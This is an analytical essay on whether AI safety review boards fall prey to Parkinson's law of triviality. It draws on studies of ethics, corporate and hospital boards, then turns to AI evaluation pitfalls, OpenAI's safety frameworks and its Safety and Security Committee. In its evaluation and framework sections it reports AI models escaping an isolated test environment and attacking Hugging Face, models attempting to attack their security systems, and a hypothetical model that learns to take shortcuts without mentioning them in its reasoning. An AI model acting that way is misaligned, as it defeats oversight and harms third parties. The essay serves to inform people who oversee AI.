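Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, built a mathematical model of a committee that decides on the public's behalf whether to adopt a project. Each member has some private information about the project and wants both a good decision and a reputation for being well informed. Outsiders cannot check the quality of that information, so they use agreement among members as one clue. Well-informed people tend to agree because they are all close to the truth, whereas poorly informed people may say anything.

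Suppose outsiders think that each of two members is equally likely to be well informed or not. A well-informed member always has the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and a poorly informed one guesses. If the two members agree, the chance that each is well informed rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%, because at least one must be guessing. Both members, including the one who was right, therefore look better if they keep a disagreement to themselves.

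In Visser and Swank's model, concern for reputation leads committee members to present a united front to the public. It also makes the unconventional decision more attractive. A committee would adopt a project that looked unpromising at the outset only if its members had good information in its favour, so adopting one makes them look well informed. If an AI board nearly always approved releases, the unconventional decision would be to delay one. Concern for reputation could then push the board towards delay, contrary to the usual worry that boards approve things too easily.

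The model shows what would follow if members and outsiders reasoned in these ways. It does not report observations of any committee, and it explains only part of Parkinson's story. Its members hide their disagreements from the public, but they can still exchange information honestly in private as long as they want broadly the same thing. Explaining why members stay silent in the meeting requires the further assumption that they are also trying to impress each other. That seems plausible for colleagues who meet regularly, especially if some can influence the others' careers, but it needs its own evidence.

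With that addition, the four members who have not studied the test results have a reason to avoid basic questions about them. Asking what a score means would reveal that they do not know, while commenting on a sentence in the draft carries no such risk. Each may also mistake the others' silence for understanding and become even less willing to ask. The specialist can display expertise by talking about the results, so concern for reputation is no reason to be brief, but it is a reason to sound certain. Admitting that the tests may have missed a dangerous ability could make the specialist look less competent than presenting a clean summary would. The board might then hear a confident account of the results, ask nothing and return to the draft.

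Letting the members submit anonymous written questions before the meeting could show whether concern for reputation keeps them silent. If they submitted many questions about the test results but asked few aloud, the reputational account would gain a good deal of support. If they asked no more in writing than aloud, fear of looking ignorant would be a poor explanation for their silence. They may have known too little to think of any questions, or the specialist's summary may have satisfied them. Published minutes would be weaker evidence, since a committee that argued fiercely before agreeing to present a united position could leave the same record as one that never argued.

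## What recorded committee meetings show

Parkinson wrote about standing committees working through an agenda, which the experiments on hidden profiles and coloured balls did not study. Other researchers have recorded such committees or read their minutes, but most counted the topics raised or the decisions that followed. Very few timed each item, although the law of triviality is about how much time a committee spends on each one.

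### Consent and risk on research ethics boards

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects in the United States. Like an AI safety review board, it considers technical work that could hurt people, and its members differ widely in how much of that work they understand. The consent form that comes with most applications is an obvious candidate for Parkinson's bicycle shed, because any careful reader can suggest better wording for it, whereas judging the risks of a new drug takes medical knowledge.

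For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded and transcribed 20 IRB meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres between November 2006 and July 2009. The boards discussed informed consent in 102 of their 104 application reviews (98%), and in 92 (88%) they raised questions about it or asked for changes.

The Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs this research, requires boards to consider six other matters. For each one, the researchers identified the applications where it was relevant but not adequately addressed, then checked whether the board raised it.

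| Matter | Applications that left a gap | Board discussed it | Board did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of vulnerable subjects | 55 | 48 (87%) | 7 (13%) |
| Minimizing risk | 82 | 65 (79%) | 17 (21%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 39 (75%) | 13 (25%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 27 (46%) | 32 (54%) |
| Weighing risks against benefits | 91 | 39 (43%) | 52 (57%) |
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 21 (40%) | 31 (60%) |

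The percentages in the last column, published by Lidz and colleagues, show how often boards failed to raise each issue, and they are easy to misread. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, a study of an ethics committee in Thailand, cites them as the shares of issues that board members raised. On that reading, vulnerable subjects would be the most neglected issue in the table, but it was the one boards raised most reliably.

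The consent figure also has a different base, since it covers all 104 reviews while the others cover only those in which the application had left a gap. The table therefore omits any discussion of risks that the application had already handled well. The contrast between 98% for consent and 43% for risks against benefits is still striking, and it looks like an example of the Law of Triviality.

According to *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* (2013), one IRB member who heard the results said that members spend all their time "fussing about the wording of the consent form". Charles Lidz, the sociologist who led the study, said that people do not read 18-page consent forms and doubted that such a form protects anybody.

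### Whether consent is the bicycle shed

The study recorded which topics came up but not how long boards discussed them, so one remark about a missing sentence in a consent form counted the same as a twenty-minute argument about consent. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), a conference poster from the same project, reported that boards appeared to give most of their attention to minimizing risks and assuring the quality of the research. They spent less time than the researchers had expected on revising the language of consent forms. Together, the findings suggest that consent came up nearly every time but did not take up most of the meeting. This is evidence against the law, but it is not conclusive, because the poster describes its findings as early and does not report how many minutes boards spent on each topic.

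Much of the talk about consent concerned what the form tells people rather than how it is worded. The project's coding manual, *Topic Codes for IRB Meetings*, has one code for a consent form's grammar and layout and others for its content. The manual's example for grammar and layout is a member pointing out that something on page 39 is not a complete sentence. Its examples for content include a reviewer who wants the form to state what additional risk a procedure carries. Although that is a discussion of consent, the reviewer's concern is risk.

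Weak applications alone can hardly explain why boards discussed consent so much more often than risks and benefits. Boards found something to question or change about consent in 92 of the 104 applications. The researchers judged almost as many, 91, inadequate on risks against benefits, but boards discussed that in only 39 cases. The counts of 92 and 91 are not strictly comparable, since the first comes from the boards' own complaints and the second from the researchers' reading.

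*An HIV Prevention Protocol Reviewed at 15 National Sites* describes how 15 ethics committees reviewed the same study, so differences between applications did not affect the results. Thirteen of them raised 82 concerns. About 35% were about consent forms, 49% were about the text of the research protocol, and only about 12% were editorial. Committees that cared mainly about wording should have raised a much larger share of editorial concerns, though the count does not measure how long they spent on each one.

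Consent is also a poor match for a bicycle shed because its stakes are not small. A trial wrongs people who join it without understanding it, even if it does them no medical harm. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes an IRB's first role as deciding whether a study balances risks and benefits well enough for people to be offered the choice of joining. A misleading consent form would undermine that choice. But the Common Rule requires boards to weigh risks against benefits as well as review consent, so legal duty cannot explain why they passed over risks and benefits in more than half of the reviews that needed that assessment.

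The evidence fits somewhat better with the idea that members focus on what they can grasp. Seventeen of the recorded meetings included community members, who have no other tie to the institution. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) found in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* that when these members were not assigned to review an application, they focused more than other reviewers on what the consent process disclosed. Similarly, a lawyer on one board said in an interview that, being neither a statistician nor a physician, they saw their main job as finding out what the researchers were doing and whether the consent form was fair about the risks.

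Another reviewer said of studies funded by the National Institutes of Health that "a lot of really good minds have already looked at this". Kamp gave the same explanation for why nobody questions the reactor. The reviewer's assumption may be correct, because the funder does review the science.

However, how easy a topic is to understand does not predict its rank in the table. Boards raised the fair selection of subjects least often, though nobody needs medical training to ask why a study excludes women or children. They raised the need to minimize risk in 79% of the cases that needed it, even though Lidz points out that a cardiologist may not know enough to judge the risks of a kidney study.

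*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) examined board meetings at eight medical centres and found that the chair and the main reviewer of each application contributed substantially while other members said little. In Parkinson's committee, by contrast, the shed takes so long because everyone joins in.

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that IRBs spend too long on scientific fine points. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* notes that the boards Lidz and colleagues recorded often asked for changes to a study's design, which most people consider outside an IRB's job. These boards, too, may have been drawn to what they could easily grasp. Which topics a board finds easy depends on its members, and medical researchers could find study design as easy to discuss as Parkinson's committee found coffee.

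In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012), Lidz called the boards' discussions thoughtful and serious but said that they sometimes failed to cover everything. He thought that boards often took the benefits of research for granted and that it is hard for an IRB to judge whether a study will teach anyone anything. To give boards more time for safety and risk, he suggested that staff could take over some routine checks, perhaps including consent, as long as the chair reviewed their work. That advice assumes that the routine checks were crowding out the harder questions, but a count of topics cannot show whether they were.

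### Corporate boards

Company directors deal with a wider range of business than an IRB, from takeovers to the dates of their own meetings, so the law of triviality should have more opportunity to affect their meetings. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) is based on the minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 board-committee meetings at companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. According to a 2012 summary of the same title from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, these minutes were a complete record of what people said and covered 2,459 decisions or updates.

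About 67% of the issues were supervisory, meaning that the board was monitoring the managers rather than making business decisions itself. The board had only one option to consider on 99% of issues, and it disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that boards spend most of their time on monitoring, but the 67% is a share of issues, not of time. The remaining third could have filled most of the meeting if those issues took long enough to discuss.

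The study cannot confirm or refute the law because it did not sort issues by their stakes or by how many directors understood them. It does suggest that boards usually receive a single finished proposal, as Parkinson's committee did for the reactor. The low rate of disagreement is harder to interpret, because directors may have been deferring to the chief executive, or the chief executive may have held back proposals they would have rejected. The directors were not entirely passive, since they asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative on about another 8%.

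In *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion*, Bonini and Lagasio (2022) also had data on the length of discussions, taken from 884 sets of Italian board minutes dated 2004 to 2016. They linked directors' attention to board size, how busy members were and how they took part in the meeting, and they found very little dissent. But Italian companies have to publish minutes only when the board votes on something that could move the share price. The sample therefore contains many important decisions but no trivial ones, so it can't test the law, which is about the difference between the two.

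A much smaller study comes closest to a test. In *An Observational Analysis of the Impact of Board Dynamics and Directors' Participation*, Pugliese, Nicholson and Bezemer filmed three meetings at each of two Australian organizations, which they call Green and Red, and timed all 48 agenda items. A change in government funding threatened both organizations' survival. The researchers classified each item as strategic (such as a report on a joint venture), operational, or about the board itself (such as its calendar). Their timings give the following averages.

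| Type of item | Green: minutes per item | Red: minutes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15.0 (8 items) | 36.7 (13 items) |
| Operational | 12.1 (5 items) | 17.9 (7 items) |
| About the board itself | 9.5 (11 items) | 20.3 (4 items) |

Both boards spent longest on strategic items. If those items had the highest stakes, this is the reverse of what the law of triviality predicts. Excluding one item that ran for nearly two hours, Red's strategic items still averaged 30 minutes. One exception was Green's longest discussion, which lasted almost 28 minutes and was about the board itself.

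The future of a small organization matters a great deal, and most of its directors can form a view on it. These strategic items therefore resemble the £10 million office move, and the long discussions of them favour the graspability reading. So do the participation figures. At Green, an average of about 20% of the directors present stayed silent on a strategic item, against about 41% on the others. At Red the figures were 12% and 17%. Part of that difference may arise only because longer discussions give more people a chance to speak.

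A simpler explanation, that directors spent more time on what they thought was important, fits equally well. The time spent on an item that was important but hard to follow would help distinguish the two explanations. Pugliese and colleagues did not rate how well the directors understood each item, so readers cannot identify such an item from their table.

The comparison between the two boards also bears on crowding out. Green's meetings lasted about two hours and Red's nearly five. Operational and board matters took roughly 55 minutes of a meeting at Green and 69 at Red, while strategic items took 40 minutes at Green and 159 at Red. Most of Red's extra time went to strategy, although Parkinson's better-known law about work and time might suggest that trivia would fill it.

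If routine business takes about an hour however long the meeting lasts, a short meeting leaves less time for important items even when nobody dwells on trivial ones. Green met monthly and Red normally every two months, so Green would have spent that hour about twice as often. With only two boards, this is only a plausible pattern. Red may have had more strategic business to discuss, or a chair less inclined to hurry people.

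Timing whole agenda items can also hide what directors talk about. During one strategic item at Green, a director asked about the wording of a paper, and the chair and a colleague explained it until the director understood exactly what it meant. The study's table includes those minutes in the time spent on strategy.

### Hospital boards and the quality of care

Hospital boards are familiar with money, but clinical quality often requires specialist knowledge. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review, found that boards spent less than half their time on quality and safety in every study that examined the question. Most boards spent 25% or less. Those that spent more than about 20% or 25% tended to perform better on quality.

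This is limited evidence of the kind of neglect that worries people about AI boards. Much of it comes from surveys in which managers and board members estimate their own use of time. Nobody knows how much time a board should spend on quality when it must also keep the hospital solvent, and well-run hospitals may simply have boards that take more interest in quality. The review also cites a finding that health system boards spent only slightly more time on finance than on quality. Finance is not trivial, so even a large gap would show only that one important subject was taking time from another.

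*Clinical focus and public accountability in English NHS Trust Board meetings* (2013) reports on the published minutes of 105 randomly chosen trusts, the bodies that run or buy care in England's National Health Service, and on 24 meetings observed at eight of them. The share of clinical items ranged from zero to 51%. This range is so wide that a board's local circumstances probably matter more than any general law of committees. The chair may be one of those circumstances, since the observers found that meetings generally ran at the chair's discretion.

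They also found that published minutes were not always accurate, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on minutes alone, including Jordan's *A Note on Committee Behaviour Patterns*.

### Which reading the records favour

These records count against the stakes reading. Jordan found no sign of it, and the two boards that Pugliese and colleagues filmed spent longer on the items that mattered most. The graspability reading has more support, particularly from the community members' attention to consent, but none of these researchers measured how many members understood an item.

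The worry about AI boards depends on items that are both important and hard. Only the IRB recordings provide much evidence about such items, and that evidence is mixed. The boards appeared to give most of their attention to risk and research quality, which suggests that a committee with enough specialists does not avoid difficult subjects. Yet the same boards often failed to ask whether a study's benefits justified its risks, so specialist knowledge of the possible harms was apparently not enough to prompt that question.

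All of this evidence comes from very few committees. In *Opening the ‘black box’*, Watson, Husband and Ireland (2020) reviewed research based on direct observation of governing boards and called it "rather sparse and inchoate". Most of the studies were entirely qualitative, and most concerned non-profit organizations, perhaps because companies are less willing to let researchers in. Committees that agree to recording may also be better run than those that refuse, since a board that spends its meetings on trivial matters has good reason to keep cameras out. They may also behave better while being recorded, though a director in the Australian study said that the cameras made no difference.

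## Which evaluation questions are hard, and when wording matters as much

Consent forms were a poor example of a trivial topic because research ethics boards often discussed risk when they discussed the forms. A similar doubt applies to the worry that AI safety boards will spend too much time on policy wording and too little on evaluations. That worry assumes that wording is easy and minor, and that evaluation questions are hard and important. Test results from 2026 mostly support the assumption about evaluations. Two OpenAI policy documents count against the assumption about wording, because small differences between them affect who has to do what.

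### When the test setup changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, has a public scoreboard, *Results*, which in November 2026 showed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The score can depend heavily on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the version released in September, scored as much as 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but no more than 62.7% on the standard one.

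ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on both setups at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. On the adapted setup, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
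| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort seems to matter a great deal if you look only at the middle column, but hardly at all if you look only at the right-hand one.

OpenAI and ARC Prize have disagreed about which setup is fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier OpenAI model scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model with its own settings and argued that a benchmark always also measures the technology around a model. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without any provider's special settings makes comparisons fair. It now publishes both scores, one to compare models under identical conditions and the other to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed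 for it.

A safety board usually wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous abilities, but a test of hacking or weapons knowledge could show the same gap between scores. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that approximate everything an attacker could extract, using the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software available. By that standard, the higher of two scores is the one that matters. OpenAI treats even that score as a lower bound, because people keep finding better setups after the test is over. Specialists can reasonably disagree about how much better the setups will get. A member who sees a reassuring score should ask which setup an attacker would use and whether the test used it.

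### When one good attempt hides the failures

Models with the same score on a single try can differ a lot in consistency. Suppose two models both score 97%. One always gets the same 97 questions out of 100 right and the other three wrong, so it still scores 97% if it has to answer each question correctly five times in a row. The other has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong on each try, so its chance of answering a question correctly five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

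Whether a board needs the score for one try or for several depends on what the test is for. Someone trying to build a weapon can ask again, so an ability that appears in one attempt out of thirty may be enough to cause harm. A safeguard has to work every time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where users sought forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would get through at least once about 36% of the time.

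Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this, while one whose request the model recognizes every time will do worse. OpenAI also uses protections besides refusals, including automatic classifiers and searches for misuse after the event, so 36% is not an estimate of how often its whole system fails. It shows only that a safeguard can have a percentage that sounds high and still be far from reliable.

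Repetition also matters for ordinary benchmark scores. ARC Prize's testing policy is to base each score on a single run, so chance may explain why GPT-6 Astra scored higher at high effort (99.9%) than at maximum effort (98.6%) on the adapted setup. The useful question for a member to ask about a safeguard is how often it fails when the same person keeps trying.

### When the model stops mentioning it

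In a hypothetical example, a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts, meaning earning a good score without doing the task properly. It penalizes shortcuts during training, but the penalty accidentally applies to what the model writes in its reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discusses openly falls by 60%, and the share of shortcuts it takes without mentioning them rises from 10% to 40%.

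A board that heard only about the 60% would probably conclude that the training had worked. Even with all three figures, it would still have to find out what the percentages are shares of. Suppose they are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, and that it took 100 before the penalty, 90 openly and 10 without mentioning them. A 60% fall leaves 36 open ones. These are now 60% of the total, so the model takes 60 shortcuts and doesn't mention 24 of them. It takes 40% fewer shortcuts than before, but more than twice as many that nobody can find by reading its reasoning.

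If the percentages are instead shares of all tasks in the run, unmentioned shortcuts rise by 30 percentage points. Total shortcuts then fall only if the model initially took shortcuts openly on more than half of the tasks. The same three figures are therefore consistent with either a partial success or a failure.

To find out which, somebody has to look for shortcuts in what the model did rather than in what it wrote, and that search may miss some too. Good results from tests of behaviour have a similar problem. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI notes that these figures describe behaviour under test conditions, without its usual cyber safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test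 from real use, so even a result of zero leaves some doubt. The board should ask the specialist whether the model did this less or the tests only detected it less.

### What a non-specialist can still ask

Anyone on a board could ask these questions, because none of them uses a technical term, but the answers are harder to judge. If the specialist replies that the adapted setup is a fair proxy for what attackers could build, few members will be able to defend a different opinion. Evaluation questions of this kind have low graspability. That does not excuse staying silent, as Parkinson's committee did, because a member who cannot assess an answer can still notice when none has been given.

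Some evaluation questions are easier, so an agenda item about an evaluation is not always as hard as Parkinson's reactor. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, the possibility that the model had seen the test problems during training, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Most board members could follow both the concern and the fix.

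### Two frameworks from one company

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made when it restructured, calls the newer document "a watered-down version" of the older one. When announcing the newer document, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

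The two frameworks cover much of the same ground, sometimes in the same sentences. The newer one does not replace the older one, so nobody edited one into the other, but comparing them shows what a board would face if somebody proposed such an edit.

| Matter | *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it judges that a release warrants this and testing is available and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
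| Internal use | Covers significant new agents that only the company uses, and the most dangerous models during development | Covers mainly released models, and in some cases internal use where a model might get around oversight |
| Who judges thresholds | Safety Advisory Group | Names nobody, but refers to the older framework for details of decision-making |
| Models at the highest threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not release unless safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
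| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |

Changing "will" to "may" weakens OpenAI's commitment to outside testing less than the words suggest, because the older framework requires such testing only if the company's own staff conclude that it is warranted and feasible. The older wording is still stronger, since an employee who thought the company had skipped a test it knew it needed could point to a broken promise, which the newer wording would not allow.

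The difference on internal use is larger. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 of the company's agents took part in the attack. Because this happened during company testing, rules that covered only released models would not have applied. The newer framework might have applied through its exception for models that get around oversight, although its wording is unclear about which cases that includes.

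The difference over who judges thresholds is the easiest to miss. In the older framework, OpenAI explains that the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold draws on test results and a holistic judgement of all the evidence, and that the Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and decides what to do next. The newer framework has almost the same sentence about holistic judgement, but nothing after it about who does the judging. Because that sentence has nothing wrong with it, a reader checking the text line by line could easily overlook the omission.

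The reference to the older framework partly fills this gap, and OpenAI says in the newer framework that the group's recommendations inform its justification for accepting a risk. The omission therefore probably has not changed who decides in practice, but it would matter more if OpenAI later changed or withdrew the older framework.

The newer framework is stricter about the size of harm. A model that contributed to 60 deaths in one incident would meet its definition but fall well short of the older one. The newer framework also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, though the company describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. Not For Private Gain's list of differences omits both points. "Watered-down" is therefore a fair description of the duties the newer framework imposes, but not of the harms it covers. The group's stronger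 point is about enforcement. A company that breaks its legal framework risks penalties under California's law, so the looser promises have the clearest legal consequences.

OpenAI has been planning to revise the older framework since the summer. In August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its *Safety* news page listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November.

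The newer framework does not appear to have changed in substance. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and policies, logged one update on 10 September to the web page introducing the framework (*Change record*, 2026). OpenAI had removed a loading indicator and added a vertical bar to the page title.

### A test for consequential wording

A board can sort edits by asking whether each one changes who must act, at what threshold, or when. An edit that changes any of these is consequential, however short it is.

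OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "27/7/365" incident response among its security measures, presumably meaning 24 hours a day. Correcting the number would be a trivial edit because it wouldn't change who responds to incidents or when.

An equally short edit to the *Preparedness Framework* could have large effects. Critical is the higher of its two levels of dangerous capability. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems without human help. If an editor changed "many" to "most", the sentence would read just as well, but a model would have to break into a larger share of such systems before the strictest rules applied to it.

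OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra suggests how much could depend on the word "many". On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. It delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The expert attacks that OpenAI cited as evidence targeted a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Whether success against those systems, together with the benchmark results, amounts to "many" is open to argument, but it would be considerably harder to argue that it amounts to "most". Astra might still have qualified another way, because a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction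 is also Critical.

The timing of a duty can matter as much as the threshold. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that OpenAI paused some of the training, but objects that the company was improvising its safeguards when it already needed them. If the framework had required OpenAI to publish the safeguards before training a model that might become Critical, the argument about them would have happened months earlier.

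The same test is less reassuring when applied to Anthropic's edit to its sentence on doubling the rate of AI progress. The company described the edit as no significant change of substance. The edit changed nothing if everyone at Anthropic already read the sentence the way the company chose, but it moved a capability threshold for anyone who read it the other way. Before calling the edit minor, someone has to ask how people had been using the sentence.

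OpenAI will face this sorting problem whenever it revises its legal framework. Its lawyers oversee the process, and only "material" updates go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or halt releases. OpenAI does not define "material" in the framework. If a lawyer classed the change from "many" to "most" as stylistic, the committee might never see it.

The test applies only to changes, so it can miss problems in wording that nobody proposes to change. The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how confident the company had to be that the safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Those sections require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A board could review every later edit carefully and never discuss what "sufficiently" means.

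### Stakes and graspability on an AI board

If consequential wording is treated as a separate category, an AI board's agenda can include both high-stakes and low-stakes items, and either kind can be easy or hard to understand. Below are predictions of how long a board will spend on each item.

| | Most members can judge it | Few members can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | Changing "will" to "may" in a promise of outside testing. Stakes reading: short. Graspability reading: long. | Deciding whether test results show that a model has reached the Critical level. Both readings: short. |
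| **Low stakes** | Choosing between the names "Critical" and "Tier 3" for a level whose definition and consequences stay the same. Both readings: long. | Choosing the memory settings for a puzzle test on which no threshold depends. Stakes reading: long. Graspability reading: short. |

The choice of name is a better example of Parkinson's bicycle shed than the "27/7/365" error, because people can have views about a name. The misprint probably falls below his point of vanishing interest and takes a few seconds to deal with.

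If the graspability reading is right, a board will spend a long time on both items in the left-hand column, but only one of those discussions is a waste. An hour on whether OpenAI must call in outside testers could be among the most useful of the year, so a record of talk mostly about wording would not establish that a board had neglected its job. The worry about AI boards is only that talk about names and style takes time from questions such as whether a model has reached the Critical level.

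Some items only appear to belong in the left-hand column. Any member can discuss whether a sentence should say "many" or "most", and a board might spend half an hour on this as a question of clear English. But to judge what the change would do, members need to know how many well-defended systems the model can break into, and the specialist may be the only one who can tell them. Even if nobody asked the specialist, the minutes would show a thorough discussion of the sentence.

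## Company safety boards compared with Parkinson's committee

A board can ask what an edit would do only if it has a specialist who can answer. Parkinson's fictional committee had one, Mr Brickworth, who knew the subject but kept quiet. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a good real-world comparison because two state attorneys general wrote its powers into agreements with the company, and its chair has testified in court about using them.

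### From giving advice to stopping releases

OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on 28 May 2024, having recently begun training a new model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other members were five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems, so six of the nine members worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. The SSC could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to evaluate and develop the company's safeguards over 90 days.

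Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the SSC in June. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer, and Altman left in September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). By November 2025 the SSC had four members, all directors, with Kolter as chair (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

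The formal position of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee changed in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) kept the new corporation under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee remained part of the nonprofit's board. Under the terms that Delaware News (2025) published, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

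Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, the SSC's role had already grown from giving advice to delaying releases before the attorneys general made that a condition. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

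### The two committees side by side

| Feature | Parkinson's committee | OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Two members have some idea what a reactor should cost | The chair and at least one other member have evaluated AI models or researched how to |
| Members | Eleven | Four in November 2025, with one more appointed in September 2026 |
| Staff | A treasurer, a secretary and a consulting engineer | No publicly known staff of its own |
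| Agenda | Numbered items, fixed before the meeting | Confidential |
| Information | Papers from the treasurer and a sub-committee | Mainly from the company, though the chair can observe its board meetings |
| Power | Approves contracts | Can require safeguards and halt releases |
| Time | About two hours for three items | Confidential, but all members are part-time |
| Record | Minutes | Confidential |

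Expertise is the clearest difference. Kolter's research includes automated tests of how robust AI models are, a subject close to that of many evaluations. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on evaluations of advanced models for the US government.

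A second specialist makes technical facts more likely to come up. If each member again mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that both Kolter and Christiano know comes up 51% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. The SSC's small size also helps, since facts that everybody knows have less of an advantage in a small group. Brickworth's worst problem was that nobody could have followed his questions, whereas Christiano can ask Kolter a technical question without first explaining what an evaluation is.

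Neither of them is a specialist in everything the SSC reviews. Kolter's list of its subjects includes attacks on AI agents, the security of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), biological weapons, and the effects of AI on mental health. When a biology test comes up, the two computer scientists could be nearly as dependent on others as the rest of the committee. By contrast, any member can have an opinion on mental health. It is also important, so a long discussion of it would not be a bicycle-shed debate, although it could still take time from biology.

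The two committees are more alike in where they get their information. Parkinson's members see what the treasurer puts in the appendix, and the SSC depends heavily on what OpenAI sends it. OpenAI lists who may propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*: the internal Safety Advisory Group, five named officers and the executive leadership. The SSC is not on the list, though it receives material changes "for oversight" and its broader powers might let it ask for a change anyway. Kolter has a source of information that Brickworth lacked, because the California agreement entitles him to observe all the corporation's board meetings and see what that board learns about safety decisions.

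### What the chair said in court

When O'Brien asked in 2025 whether the SSC had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. He answered the following May, when he testified in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman, the company and others of betraying its nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). Kolter said the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions or requests for more data before a final review had also ended up delaying a model "many other times". He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority, according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript.

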